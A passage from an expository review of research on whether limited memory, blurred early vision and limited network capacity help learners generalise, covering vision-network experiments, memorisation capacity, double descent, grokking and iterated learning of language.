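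Reading-time experiments also test a different claim from Newport's, because she wanted to explain how children acquire grammar, whereas these experiments measure how adults process language word by word. Memory limits could slow an adult's reading of a difficult sentence without having helped them learn grammar. In Bu and colleagues' experiments, the network whose memory grew during training did best on grammar but fitted reading times worse than the same design with a fixed memory limit. A network whose memory is nearly perfect by the end of training is a poor model of an adult reader, even if its early limits helped it learn as a child might.

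## Tests of blurred and degraded early input in vision models

Robustness is easier to measure in vision than in language, because an experimenter can degrade a picture by a known amount and count how often a network still recognises it. Human vision also starts out limited and improves with age, as Newport thought memory did. Raj and Gandhi (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, put a newborn's visual acuity below 20/600, meaning that a baby must be within 20 feet to see what an adult could make out from 600. Acuity takes a few years to reach the adult level. Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023), in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, note that newborns also have very low contrast sensitivity, so they miss faint patterns as well as fine ones.

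Blur removes texture and fine detail but leaves an object's outline and the layout of its parts. Some researchers therefore think that babies' poor eyesight forces them to rely on overall shape, and that this habit later helps them recognise things in fog, in bad light or at a distance.

### Blurred faces, then sharp ones

Children born with cataracts who gain clear sight only after surgery often have lasting trouble perceiving the layout of faces. The usual explanation is that the brain must see faces during an early critical period. Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018), in *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, suggested that these children's first eyesight is too good, because they skip the blurred stage of normal infant vision.

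They tested this with a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across an image to detect patterns such as edges. A unit's receptive field is the area of the image that affects it. To imitate a newborn's sight, they used Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and nearby pixels. The strength of the blur, σ, is measured in pixels, and a pixel σ away from the centre gets about 61 per cent of the centre pixel's weight.

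Networks trained on blurred faces and then sharp ones recognised faces best across a range of resolutions, according to the National Eye Institute's *NIH-funded study proposes blurry vision in babies may guide brain development* (2018). Networks trained on the same images in the opposite order did poorly, and those trained only on sharp images did even worse. Training on blurred images also widened the networks' receptive fields, which stayed wide after the images became sharp. The study's senior investigator, Pawan Sinha, cautioned that such networks may differ from human vision in important ways.

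Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, repeated the experiment and added a network that saw blurred and sharp images mixed together throughout. It beat the blurred-then-sharp network at every level of blur. A network given only 500 passes through the mixture also did better than one given 250 passes through blurred faces before its 500 mixed passes. The wide receptive fields didn't help either, since features learned from sharp images transferred better to new faces and indoor scenes.

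Their results weaken the evidence from networks for the hypothesis, though they don't settle what happens in children. Vogelsang and colleagues had tested their networks on both blurred and sharp faces, which gave an advantage to any network trained on both, whatever the order. On sharp faces alone, the network trained only on sharp faces did better than the one that began with blurred faces.

### What networks forget when the blur stops

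Blurring early images has helped even less with objects. Avberšek, Zeman and Op de Beeck (2021), in *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*, trained networks on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained one network on five sets of images in turn, each sharper than the last. It learned to recognise the blurriest images in the first stage, but its accuracy on them fell to zero as soon as the second stage began. Another network, trained with some of the earlier images kept in each new stage, ended with 32 per cent accuracy on the blurriest images but only 51 per cent on ordinary photographs, compared with 60 per cent for a network trained only on ordinary photographs.

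Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, found the same pattern with 16 categories. A network trained on blurred images and then sharp ones was hardly more robust to blur than one trained only on sharp images. A network trained throughout on an equal mix of blurred and sharp images recognised blurred images about as well as people did. Jang and Tong had earlier found that networks trained first on blurred images stayed robust to blur when they learned faces but not when they learned objects. This may be because faces differ mainly in layout, which survives blur, whereas many objects are easy to recognise by texture.

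### Measuring reliance on shape

Recognising blurred pictures doesn't prove that a network uses overall shape. The usual test, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues devised, has 1,200 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin. The score is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Shape bias is the percentage of shape answers among those that match either the shape or the texture. If a network names the shape in 300 images, the texture in 200 and something else in 700, its shape bias is 60 per cent, although it recognised the shape in only a quarter of the images. Adults score about 96 per cent, and ordinary networks usually score between 20 and 40 per cent.

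Mixed training only slightly increased shape bias in Yoshihara and colleagues' networks. The most shape-biased network had seen only blurred images, and its accuracy on images with altered textures was much lower. The researchers also covered alternate squares of a picture with grey, which keeps the overall layout. This hardly affects people, but blur training did not help the networks recognise these pictures.

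Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, found a larger effect with stronger blur. They trained eight network designs on 1,000 categories, randomly giving each image either no blur or blur with a σ of 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels. These networks chose the shape over 60 per cent of the time. Networks trained with weaker blur, set to match how often things look out of focus in daily life, shifted only slightly towards shape. Yoshihara and colleagues had used a σ of at most 4, which may explain much of the difference.

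Jang and Tong also tested 19 kinds of image corruption, and blur training significantly improved accuracy on 14. These included noise and digital compression, which were absent from the training images. Strong blur did not help with fog, snow, frost or reduced contrast. It helped a little against adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to fool the network, raising accuracy on one such test from 13.6 to 19.6 per cent.

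### Imitating 25 years of eyesight

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, went beyond blur. From decades of measurements of human eyesight, they worked out how sharpness, colour vision and contrast sensitivity change between birth and age 25, and altered their training images to match. To imitate low contrast sensitivity, they split each image into wave-like patterns, from coarse to fine, and deleted any whose power fell below

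T = βP(1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1).

P is the power of the strongest pattern, C is contrast sensitivity as a share of its adult peak, and t is age in months. β controls how high the threshold starts, and λ controls how fast it falls. In one version β is 0.0001 and λ is 150, so a newborn misses anything with less than about a ten-thousandth of the strongest pattern's power. Most of an image's power is in its coarse patterns, so even this low threshold removes a lot of detail. When C reaches 1, the threshold is zero and the image keeps all its detail.

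Lu and colleagues trained a standard network design, ResNet-50, on 1.5 million images in 565 categories. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 34 per cent and an accuracy of 63 per cent. In a version where each pass through the images counted as four months of age, shape bias rose to 70 per cent and accuracy to 65 per cent. The slowest version, at one month per pass, reached a shape bias of 90 per cent, about the level of young children. An intermediate version reached 83 per cent but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, so beyond some point, relying more on shape lowers accuracy.

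Contrast mattered more than blur for shape bias. In single training runs, imitating only the growth of contrast sensitivity gave a shape bias of 73 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for blur alone and 85 per cent for all three together. This may help explain why earlier experiments, which mostly varied blur, had weaker results.

The intermediate version was also more robust. On the most severely corrupted images, it was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network for noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate for faults such as heavy compression. Under the strongest version of a common adversarial attack, projected gradient descent, its accuracy was 39 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the ordinary network. These attacks were mild, though, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of the smallest step in an ordinary image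 file. Networks trained on adversarial images did better against this kind of attack, but worse against random noise.

### Comparison with larger models

Sutton's bitter lesson suggests that more data and computation would produce the same gains without imitating infancy. Scale does raise shape bias, which reached 87 per cent in 2023 in Google's ViT-22B, a transformer for images with 22 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues' best network scored slightly higher with about 25 million parameters and far fewer images, so on this measure their method mainly saves resources rather than achieving something scale cannot.

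A high shape bias can also mislead. Lu and colleagues found that networks trained on images with swapped textures score well on it, yet poorly on IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 pictures in which the layout of a scene forms a hidden shape, such as a cat made out of the buildings of a city. These are the percentages of pictures in which each model named the shape:

| Model | Hidden shape named |
|---|---|
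| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 8.7% |
| ResNet-50, texture-swapped images | 14.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.2% |
| Large vision transformer (ViT-L) | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.2% |
| ResNet-50, slowest imitation of infancy | 36.2% |

The comparison with the three chatbots is weaker than it looks. Lu and colleagues write that they told these models to look for the shape, but the prompt they print asks only for the one label out of 1,000 that fits the image, so a model that answers with something from the city has not made an obvious mistake. Newer models have replaced all three, so the scores don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. Lu and colleagues also compared robustness to corrupted images only with networks of similar size, so their results don't show whether scale would have brought the same gains in robustness.

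### Order, variety or a limit on the learner

Blurring early images could help because the blur comes first, because the network sees more varied images, or because the learner is limited. Raj and Gandhi's experiments do the most to distinguish these explanations. They trained a network for 200 passes through 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, then tested it on 15 kinds of corruption it had not seen. Their own method began with strong blur and reduced it over the first 40 passes. They still blurred one image in five during the remaining 160 passes to prevent forgetting.

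| Training | Error on clean images | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp images only | 5.4% | 24.6% |
| Blur first, some blur kept | 6.6% | 17.6% |
| One image in five blurred throughout | 6.2% | 18.0% |
| Blur first, then sharp images only | 20.2% | 23.5% |
| Sharp first, then blur | 15.0% | 36.0% |
| Network's own signals smoothed at first | 5.8% | 27.9% |

Simply mixing in some blurred images gave 6.6 of the 7.0 points of improvement on corrupted images. Raj and Gandhi credit the other 0.4 to the early period of poor vision, but their method scored 18.8 per cent in another of their comparisons, so a gap that small could be chance. The network that saw sharp images first did badly, but it also spent 160 passes at the strongest level of blur, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of order either.

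The network that went from blur straight to sharp images made nearly four times as many errors on clean images as the ordinary one. Raj and Gandhi attribute this to forgetting, but forgetting how to recognise blurred images shouldn't make a network worse at sharp ones. They set out to challenge an earlier claim by Alessandro Achille and colleagues that early blur does lasting harm to a network, but the result fits that claim better than it fits forgetting.

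Order has mattered more in some other experiments. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, trained networks without labels on videos of objects. On their error measure for corrupted images, a network that saw only full colour scored 90.8. One that saw images with varying amounts of colour in random order scored 87.3, and one that progressed from grey to colour scored 84.8. Variety therefore accounts for 3.5 points of the gain and order for 2.5. A network that went from colour to grey scored 94.1, worse than the one that saw only full colour.

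Cai and colleagues then combined colour, blur and the continuity of video in the first 30 per cent of training on footage from a child's head camera. All four networks tested did better on corrupted images from that footage after this training than after ordinary training or training with a shuffled early stage. On silhouettes, where only shape can help, only one of the four beat its ordinarily trained counterpart. Lu and colleagues also shuffled the ages in their method and found a lower shape bias, but did not report how shuffling affected robustness to corruption.

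These training schedules change the images but not the network's size or the computation it does on each image. They therefore test limits on data quality rather than on computation, much as Elman's staged sentences did. Raj and Gandhi's method even took about one per cent longer than ordinary training.

Curriculum by Smoothing, an existing method in the last row of their table, comes closer to an imposed limit. It blurs the signals inside the network and gradually removes the blur. This made the network worse on corrupted images but cut the success rate of adversarial attacks from 54 to 46 per cent. Yoshihara and colleagues also constrained the network itself by replacing its first layer with fixed filters modelled on the brain's first stage of visual processing, but this hardly changed the effects of blur training.

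Poor data and a limited learner are harder to tell apart in babies, because the eye and the visual cortex are both immature at birth. Lu and colleagues used measurements that reflect the combined effect, and their method represents all of it as changes to the image.

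## Limited capacity in large networks: when memorising gives way to general rules

Limiting a network's parameters restricts how much it can store, while blurred images and fading memory reduce the information that reaches it. Large language models train on far more text than they could store word for word, so limited capacity may still push them towards general rules despite their many parameters.

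### When bigger networks overfit less

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers and translation transformers of many sizes. As the networks grew, their error on new examples typically fell, rose to a peak at about the size where a network could only just fit its training examples, then fell again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues had already named this pattern double descent. The bias-variance split seems to imply that the second fall should not happen, because a network with too many parameters will fit the noise in its data and predict badly.

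The position of the peak depends on what Nakkiran and colleagues call effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. Longer training raises this number, so the test error of one large network can fall, rise and fall again during training. Adding examples moves the peak towards larger networks, so a network that was past the peak may end up at it. In one case, a translation transformer did worse when trained on 4.5 times as many sentences.

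Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a network at the peak can fit all its examples in effectively only one way, so fitting any wrong labels worsens its answers on other cases. A much larger network can fit the same examples in many ways, and training tends to find one that fits the wrong labels and still does well on new cases. Wrong labels make the peak higher, but it sometimes appears without them.

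In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) trained networks on photographs from ten categories with all the labels random. The best possible prediction was therefore a probability of one tenth for each category, which gives a loss of 2.303 in natural logarithms. Near the peak, ordinary networks had an average loss of 8.659 because they gave high probabilities to wrong answers. When Cheng and Spiegel averaged the predictions of networks sampled by a noisier training method that favours small weights, the loss was 2.303. This average also showed no pronounced peak when only a fifth of the labels were random.

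The sampled networks differed from the ordinary ones in both training and averaging, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. Averaging 32 or more ordinary networks also removed the rise in error when a fifth of the labels were random, but averaging 16 did not remove it when all the labels were random. Much of the peak therefore seems to be variance, which a designer can reduce by averaging networks or by shrinking them.

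Double descent is less specific to modern AI than it first seemed. Wilson traces it back about three decades before Belkin's work and notes that it also occurs in linear models and in random forests, which combine many decision trees. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, perhaps because standard training practices remove it. The number of parameters may be a poor measure of a network's complexity. Wilson notes that beyond the peak in test error, larger networks can be more compressible than smaller ones that fit the data about equally well, so a network with more parameters may have found a simpler solution.

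### A built-in preference for simple functions

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) measures the preference for simplicity on a problem small enough that the possible functions can be counted. The input is a string of seven zeros and ones, and the output is a single zero or one. There are 128 possible inputs, and so 2¹²⁸ possible functions. If a network learns the right outputs for 64 inputs, 2⁶⁴ functions (about 18 quintillion) still fit those outputs, much as in Ebtekar and colleagues' counting example.

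The researchers set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time, before any training. They estimated the complexity K of each function by how far its list of outputs could be compressed. Each extra bit of complexity roughly halved a function's probability, in line with

P(f) ∝ 2^(−K).

But each extra bit also doubles the number of functions. Functions with a complexity of 60 bits are about a thousand times as numerous as those with 50, and the network is about a thousand times less likely to compute any one of them. The two effects cancel, so the network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. A learner without this bias would almost always compute a complex one.

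Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias towards simple functions in one type of network by drawing its starting weights from a wider range. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the greater number of complex ones. Networks with the weaker and stronger bias both fit the same 64 examples perfectly, but the weakly biased ones generalised much worse when the true function was simple. Both did badly when it was very complex. The wider range also worsened results on handwritten digits and small photographs.

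Mingard and colleagues also compared the bias with an imposed limit by discarding every solution more complex than a chosen cap. A learner that picked at random among the remaining solutions had the lowest error when the cap equalled the complexity of the true function, and its error rose steadily as the cap loosened. The strongly biased network's error hardly changed as the cap rose above that point. The cap therefore helped only a learner that lacked a good bias. Setting it well also required knowing how complex the true function was, because with a tighter cap the learners usually couldn't fit their examples.

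These experiments explain why large networks generalise at all, but not why some do much better than others. Mingard and colleagues expect that training adds useful biases, especially in models such as GPT-4.

### How much a network can memorise

Even a network that prefers simple solutions may store individual examples if it has room. It is hard to tell how much it has stored from ordinary text, because a network that completes a sum correctly may have memorised that sum or learned to add. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separated the two by training transformers on random data. They drew each token at random from a list of 2,048, so each carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and a passage of 64 tokens carried 704. Nothing in such a passage helps to predict the next token, so a network that does better than chance on its training passages must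 have stored something about them. The amount it has memorised is

(11 bits × number of tokens) − (total loss on those tokens, in bits).

Morris and colleagues trained each network on larger and larger random datasets. Networks memorised the small datasets completely, but beyond a certain size the total number of bits they memorised stopped growing. This maximum was proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits each. The networks stored each parameter in 16 bits, and using 32 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower limits on capacity, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

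At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with one million parameters can store 3.6 million bits, enough for about 5,100 random passages, or 327,000 tokens. If it trained on 10,000 such passages, it could store only about half of the information in them. One network in the study had 1.06 million parameters and stored 3.75 million bits, close to this estimate.

Ordinary text takes less room because much of it is predictable. If a good model of English needs four bits per token, the million-parameter network could store about 900,000 tokens, or 14,000 passages of 64 tokens. With more text than that, it can't keep reducing its training loss by storing passages one at a time, but it can still learn patterns that many passages share.

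Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with real web text. A network's predictions of new text got worse as the amount of training text approached its capacity, then improved quickly once the text exceeded it, which is double descent again. The researchers also gave networks the first half of a training passage and checked whether they could reproduce the rest. With enough training text, the networks did so no more often than for passages they had never seen, so their correct completions came from good prediction rather than recall.

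Morris and colleagues suggest that a network with no capacity left to memorise has to share information between examples, which leads to general rules. This resembles the less-is-more hypothesis, but the experiment varied the data as well as the network. Adding text and removing parameters both bring a network closer to its capacity, but only adding text also gives it more evidence. A smaller network might start to generalise sooner and still end up worse than a larger one.

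The estimate may also help explain the mixed results from human-like memory limits. At four bits per token, Madhyastha and Adamcova's 124-million-parameter network had room to store the 10-million-word text several times over, but not quite all of the 100-million-word text. Its five-token attention window helped much more with the smaller text, where the network had too much capacity to be forced to generalise. This explanation is only a possibility, because five passes may have been too few for the network to memorise much.

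### Generalising first and memorising later

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, dispute the idea that networks memorise until they run out of capacity and only then generalise. They built an artificial language of 60 words in six categories of ten. Every sentence had one word from each of five categories in a fixed order, plus a word from the sixth at the beginning or the end. There were 100,000 possible five-word cores, and the networks saw 50,000 of them.

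Specifying a sentence would take 20.93 bits for a learner that knew the grammar perfectly but not which sentences had appeared, and 35.44 bits for one that knew nothing. In networks of three sizes, the number of bits needed for familiar and unfamiliar sentences fell together towards 20.93 from the start of training, so the networks were learning the grammar before they memorised sentences. After that, the smallest network stayed near that level, while the two larger ones assigned increasingly high probabilities to sentences they had seen and got worse at predicting new ones. By the end, the largest network gave almost every familiar sentence a higher probability than an equally grammatical unfamiliar one.

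The differences between the three networks still fit their capacities well. Recording which 50,000 of the 100,000 cores had appeared takes about 100,000 bits. Judging by their dimensions, the networks had roughly 2,000, 29,000 and 200,000 parameters, which at 3.6 bits each could store about 7,000, 100,000 and 700,000 bits. The smallest could not have stored the list, the middle one could only just have stored it, and the largest had several times the room it needed. Here limited capacity helped the smallest network by keeping it at the general rule it had already found.

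Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain when this kind of switch happens. In one of their three settings, a transformer predicts the next ball drawn from an urn, given the earlier draws. The training series all come from a fixed set of urns, each used repeatedly. The network can memorise these urns and work out which one produced the current series, or it can treat every urn as new and estimate its mix of colours from the balls drawn so far. If there are eight colours and 5 of the first 12 balls are red, the second, general method gives red a probability of (5 + 1)/(12 + 8), or 30 per cent. Memorising works better on the training urns but fails on new ones.

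Wurgaft and colleagues describe the network's behaviour as a blend of the two methods. The weight on memorising is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK.

N is the number of training steps. ΔL is how much lower the loss on the training tasks is for memorising than for the general method, and ΔK is how much more complex memorising is. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data each method needs, then adjusted it with a fitted exponent, β. Two more fitted numbers, α and γ, set how quickly evidence from training builds up.

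Suppose that γ is 1, α is 0.5, ΔL is 0.1 and ΔK is 5. After 100 steps, η is −4 and memorising gets 2 per cent of the weight. After 2,500 steps the two methods have equal weight, and after 10,000 memorising gets 99 per cent. Training on more urns makes memorising more complex, because there are more urns to store, and less useful, because the stored urns cover the possible mixtures better. If this doubled ΔK and halved ΔL, the switch would come after 40,000 steps instead of 2,500. A network trained on sufficiently varied tasks might therefore keep to the general method throughout training.

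Across many settings, the formula explained 97 per cent of the variance in the transformers' answers on a task that required inferring a linear rule, and agreed with 92 per cent of their answers on a classification task. Wider networks switched to memorising more readily, which the formula captured with a lower β. But β is fitted to the networks' behaviour, so the finding that wider networks "penalise" complexity less partly restates that they memorise more. The researchers also chose settings in which only two methods mattered, and they tested the formula only on tasks from training.

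Wurgaft and colleagues based their approach on rational analysis, the tradition in psychology that led to resource-rational analysis. Their account resembles Zhou and colleagues' model of how people remember tunes, in which a shorter program can make up for a few wrong notes. In the transformers, though, accumulating evidence overrides the preference for simplicity, as it would a soft bias.

### Grokking and the size of the network

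Some networks memorise first and generalise later. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues described small transformers that learned their training examples perfectly, did badly on new ones for a long time and then improved sharply. This is called grokking. The usual test is arithmetic with numbers that wrap round at a prime p. With p = 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which wraps round to 3.

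Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of all possible divisions modulo a given prime and tested them on the other half. For p = 113, the training half has 6,328 divisions. Each answer takes about 6.8 bits to store, so memorising them all takes about 43,000 bits. Using Morris and colleagues' method, Song and Ye measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter for their networks, so a network would need about 55,000 parameters to memorise the training half.

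If capacity alone decided the matter, networks larger than this would memorise before they generalised. But many of them generalised at once, with no delay. Song and Ye therefore compared how long the two kinds of learning take. To time memorising by itself, they gave the networks random answers containing the same amount of information. The number of passes through the data was roughly

12 × e^(11.1f),

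where f is the share of the network's capacity that the data would fill. A network that the data would half fill needed about 3,100 passes, and one twice as large about 190. Generalising also got faster with size, but much more gradually, with the time roughly halving when the number of parameters doubled. Small networks therefore find the rule before they have time to memorise, while larger ones memorise first.

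The network size at which the two times were equal was a good predictor of where grokking began. Over ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, although grokking typically began in networks about a third smaller than predicted. The fitted formulas also predicted that no network would grok consistently for primes above about 168. Song and Ye found no network size that showed a delay in all ten runs for 193, 197 or 199, but they found five cases of consistent grokking between 173 and 191. Each training setup needs its own calibration, and the results for deeper networks were inconclusive.

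Limited capacity thus changes the order in which these networks learn, but the larger ones still reach the rule. One explanation, which Song and Ye attribute to Varma and colleagues, is that networks memorise quickly, but the general rule fits the same data with smaller weights. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, then slowly pushes them towards the rule, creating a pressure to compress even when they have enough capacity to memorise the data.

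Two differences may explain why Wang and colleagues' networks went from general rules to memorising instead. The networks were trained without weight decay, and in the language they learned, remembering which sentences had appeared lowered the training loss below what the grammar could achieve. In the division task, the rule and the memorised answers fit the training data equally well, so memorising has no long-run advantage. This corresponds to ΔL = 0 in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, which then never favours memorising. But the formula leaves out how long each method takes to learn, so it can't explain why large networks memorise first.

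### A pressure to compress, at another scale

These results can be used to estimate how tightly capacity limits the largest models. The table assumes 3.6 bits per parameter, a figure Morris and colleagues measured in networks of up to about 20 million parameters, so the estimates are rough.

| Model | Parameters | Estimated capacity | Training text | Capacity per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 3.6 gigabytes | 15 trillion tokens | 0.002 bits |
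| DeepSeek-V4, smaller | 284 billion | 130 gigabytes | about 33 trillion tokens | 0.03 bits |
| DeepSeek-V4, larger | 1.6 trillion | 720 gigabytes | 33 trillion tokens | 0.17 bits |

None of these models could store more than a small part of its training text. At the same assumed four bits per token, even the larger DeepSeek model has room for only about 4 per cent. Large models are therefore limited learners in this respect, and most of what they learn has to apply to more than one passage.

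Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate that an adult has learned about 12.5 million bits about English allows a rough comparison with people. That is between 0.1 and 1.3 bits for each of the 10 million to 100 million words from which a person learns language. The larger DeepSeek model is in the same range, at about 0.24. But its total capacity is some 460,000 times what the adult has learned about English, and it has room for many rare facts that a person would never learn. The gap in capacity may be smaller than this, because the adult figure is what a person has learned, not the most they could learn.

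This agrees with Griffiths's argument in that a shortage of some resource shapes the solutions a learner finds, but the resource differs. Griffiths explains human biases partly by how little data people get, whereas a large model has so much data that it runs short of storage. Developers can also relax this limit by adding parameters. In DeepSeek's case, the extra parameters improved the larger model's knowledge without any obvious harm to its reasoning.

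## Do limits help because language was shaped by limited minds?

A small memory might help a language learner if people with small memories shaped the world's languages, because the learner would start with expectations that suit those languages. Similarly, being right-handed helps with scissors only because right-handed people designed most of them. Newport's hypothesis and the work on model capacity don't need this history, since they attribute the benefit to how a limited learner handles its data. Unlike them, the historical explanation predicts that a limit will stop helping when the data come from a source that never had that limit.

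### Languages that fit their speakers' memories

The psychologists Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater call the need to recode speech before it fades the "now-or-never bottleneck". According to their abstract in Neuroscience News' *“Now or Never Bottleneck” Explains Language Acquisition* (2016), the recoded version soon fades too, so listeners must recode it again, turning sounds into words and words into phrases. Listeners must also use everything they know to predict what is coming.

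Christiansen and Chater think that this pressure also changes languages. *A commentary on "The now-or-never bottleneck"* (2015) quotes their view that it constantly wears down a language's forms, as when "going to" becomes "gonna". They also expect closely related words to sit near each other. The commentary points out that these effects can conflict. For example, a language that puts the verb at the end of the sentence gives listeners more clues for predicting it but makes them remember those clues for longer. Such conflicts may be why languages have settled on different arrangements and keep changing.

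The linguist Simon Kirby studied a second bottleneck, the small number of examples each learner gets. In his model, iterated learning, each learner in a chain learns from what the previous one produced. Suppose a language has names for 16 objects, which come in four colours and four shapes, and each child hears eight of the names. If every object has its own unrelated name (a holistic language), the child has to invent the other eight, and half the language changes in a generation. If each name combines a colour word with a shape word (a compositional language), the child can work out all 16, provided that the examples include every colour and every shape. So only compositional languages survive the bottleneck. In *Iterated learning and the evolution of language*, Kirby, Griffiths and Smith (2014) present the shift from holistic to compositional languages through repeated transmission as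 a key finding, and regard it as an adaptation by language itself.

Something similar happens with material that isn't language. In *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, people memorised a set of sequences and recalled them one by one, and each person's answers became the next person's training set. The sequences came to have statistical properties like those of language, although nobody was communicating. The researchers attribute this to limits on memory, but it is hard to separate the effect of those limits from the effects of other features of people's minds that make some sequences easier to recall.

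### Why a chain of learners ends up at its prior

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain leads if its members are Bayesian. Every learner has the same prior, P(i), for each language i. A learner who hears data d adopts language i with its posterior probability,

P(i | d) = P(d | i) P(i) / P(d),

where P(d) is the probability of hearing d, averaged over all languages in proportion to the prior. Choosing a language this way is called sampling. Now suppose that the previous speaker's language follows the prior. The learner then hears d with probability P(d). Adding up over everything the learner might hear, the chance of ending up with language i is

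Σ P(i | d) P(d) = Σ P(d | i) P(i) = P(i).

P(d) cancels, and the probabilities of everything a speaker of i might say add up to one, so a chain that matches the prior will keep matching it. By a standard theorem, the chain will reach this state from any starting point, as long as every language can eventually turn into every other and the chain doesn't just cycle between them. The first speaker's language is only one piece of evidence, while the prior acts on every learner.

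In an example with two languages, learners give language 1 a prior probability of 0.8 and language 2 a prior of 0.2. Each learner hears one example, which fits the speaker's language 90 per cent of the time and the other language the rest of the time. The learner gives language 1 a probability of 0.97 after an example that fits it, and 0.31 after one that fits language 2. A speaker of language 1 therefore has a probability of about 0.91 of passing it on (0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.31), and a speaker of language 2 has a probability of about 0.37 of producing a learner of language 1 (0.1 × 0.97 + 0.9 × 0.31). The chain settles when switches in the two directions balance, which happens when the probability of language 1 equals its prior of 0.8.

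Giving each learner three examples makes languages more stable but doesn't change the final result. If the first speaker uses language 2, these are the chances that a later learner speaks language 1:

| Learners since the first speaker | One example each | Three examples each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 11% |
| 5 | 77% | 41% |
| 10 | 80% | 61% |
| 20 | 80% | 75% |
| Eventually | 80% | 80% |

For learners who sample, limiting the information that passes between generations only speeds up the change. Griffiths and Kalish conclude that languages can become structured without this bottleneck. That is a problem for explanations of the structure that rely on limited communication alone, the third limit in Griffiths's later account.

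By contrast, learners who always adopt the most probable language switch after one contrary example. In the same example, each generation therefore passes on its language 90 per cent of the time, and the chain spends half its time in each language. The prior for language 1 makes no difference until it rises above 0.9. Beyond that, a single example can never overcome it, and everyone speaks language 1.

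Griffiths and Kalish also simulated these learners with four meanings and four possible words, which allowed 256 holistic languages and four compositional ones. Each group got half of the prior, so each compositional language began 64 times as probable as each holistic one. If speakers make mistakes 5 per cent of the time, an example that fits a holistic language and contradicts a compositional one favours the holistic language by a factor of 57, which is too little to outweigh the prior. Learners with one or two examples therefore always chose compositional languages, while holistic ones began to appear with three. The bottleneck matters here, as Kirby argued, but it only strengthens a preference that learners already have. When the compositional languages shared 1 per cent of the prior, these learners never chose one.

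Griffiths and Kalish include in the prior anything that makes some languages easier to learn than others, such as a limited working memory, so it need not be inborn knowledge of language. If small memories favour certain languages, those languages should become common. *Iterated Learning* (2007) reports some evidence that human chains converge on learners' biases as predicted, from an experiment in which people learned a mathematical relationship from earlier learners' answers. The theorem assumes that the world people talk about has no influence on which languages are probable. When later researchers dropped this assumption, their theory and experiments both showed that the structure of the meanings shapes languages too.

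The convergence result explains how sharing a limit could help a newcomer. After a long chain, languages appear in the proportions of the chain's prior, here 80 per cent for language 1 and 20 per cent for language 2. Suppose a newcomer hears one example, which fits the right language 70 per cent of the time. A newcomer with the same prior should always guess language 1, and will be right 80 per cent of the time. One with no preference will follow the example and be right 70 per cent of the time. But if some other process had reversed the proportions of the two languages, the first newcomer would be right 20 per cent of the time and the second still 70.

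### Keeping related things close together

The need to learn from a few examples can explain why languages reuse parts, but not which parts they reuse. Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, imagine a language in which "gol" means a cat's head together with a dog's head, and "nar" means their two bodies. "A gol with a nar" then describes a cat with a dog. This language is as systematic as English, yet nobody would speak it. Futrell and Hahn argue that real languages also have to make it easy to predict what comes next without remembering much.

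They measure the memory needed with a quantity called predictive information. Let h₁ be the average uncertainty, in bits, about the next symbol for someone who remembers nothing, h₂ the uncertainty for someone who remembers one symbol, and so on. Let h be the uncertainty for someone who remembers everything. Then

E = (h₁ − h) + (h₂ − h) + (h₃ − h) + …

If the uncertainty about the next symbol is 4 bits with no memory, 3 bits with one symbol of memory and 2.5 bits with two or more, E is (4 − 2.5) + (3 − 2.5) = 2 bits. A language has a low E when the next symbol can be predicted from the last few symbols nearly as well as from the whole past.

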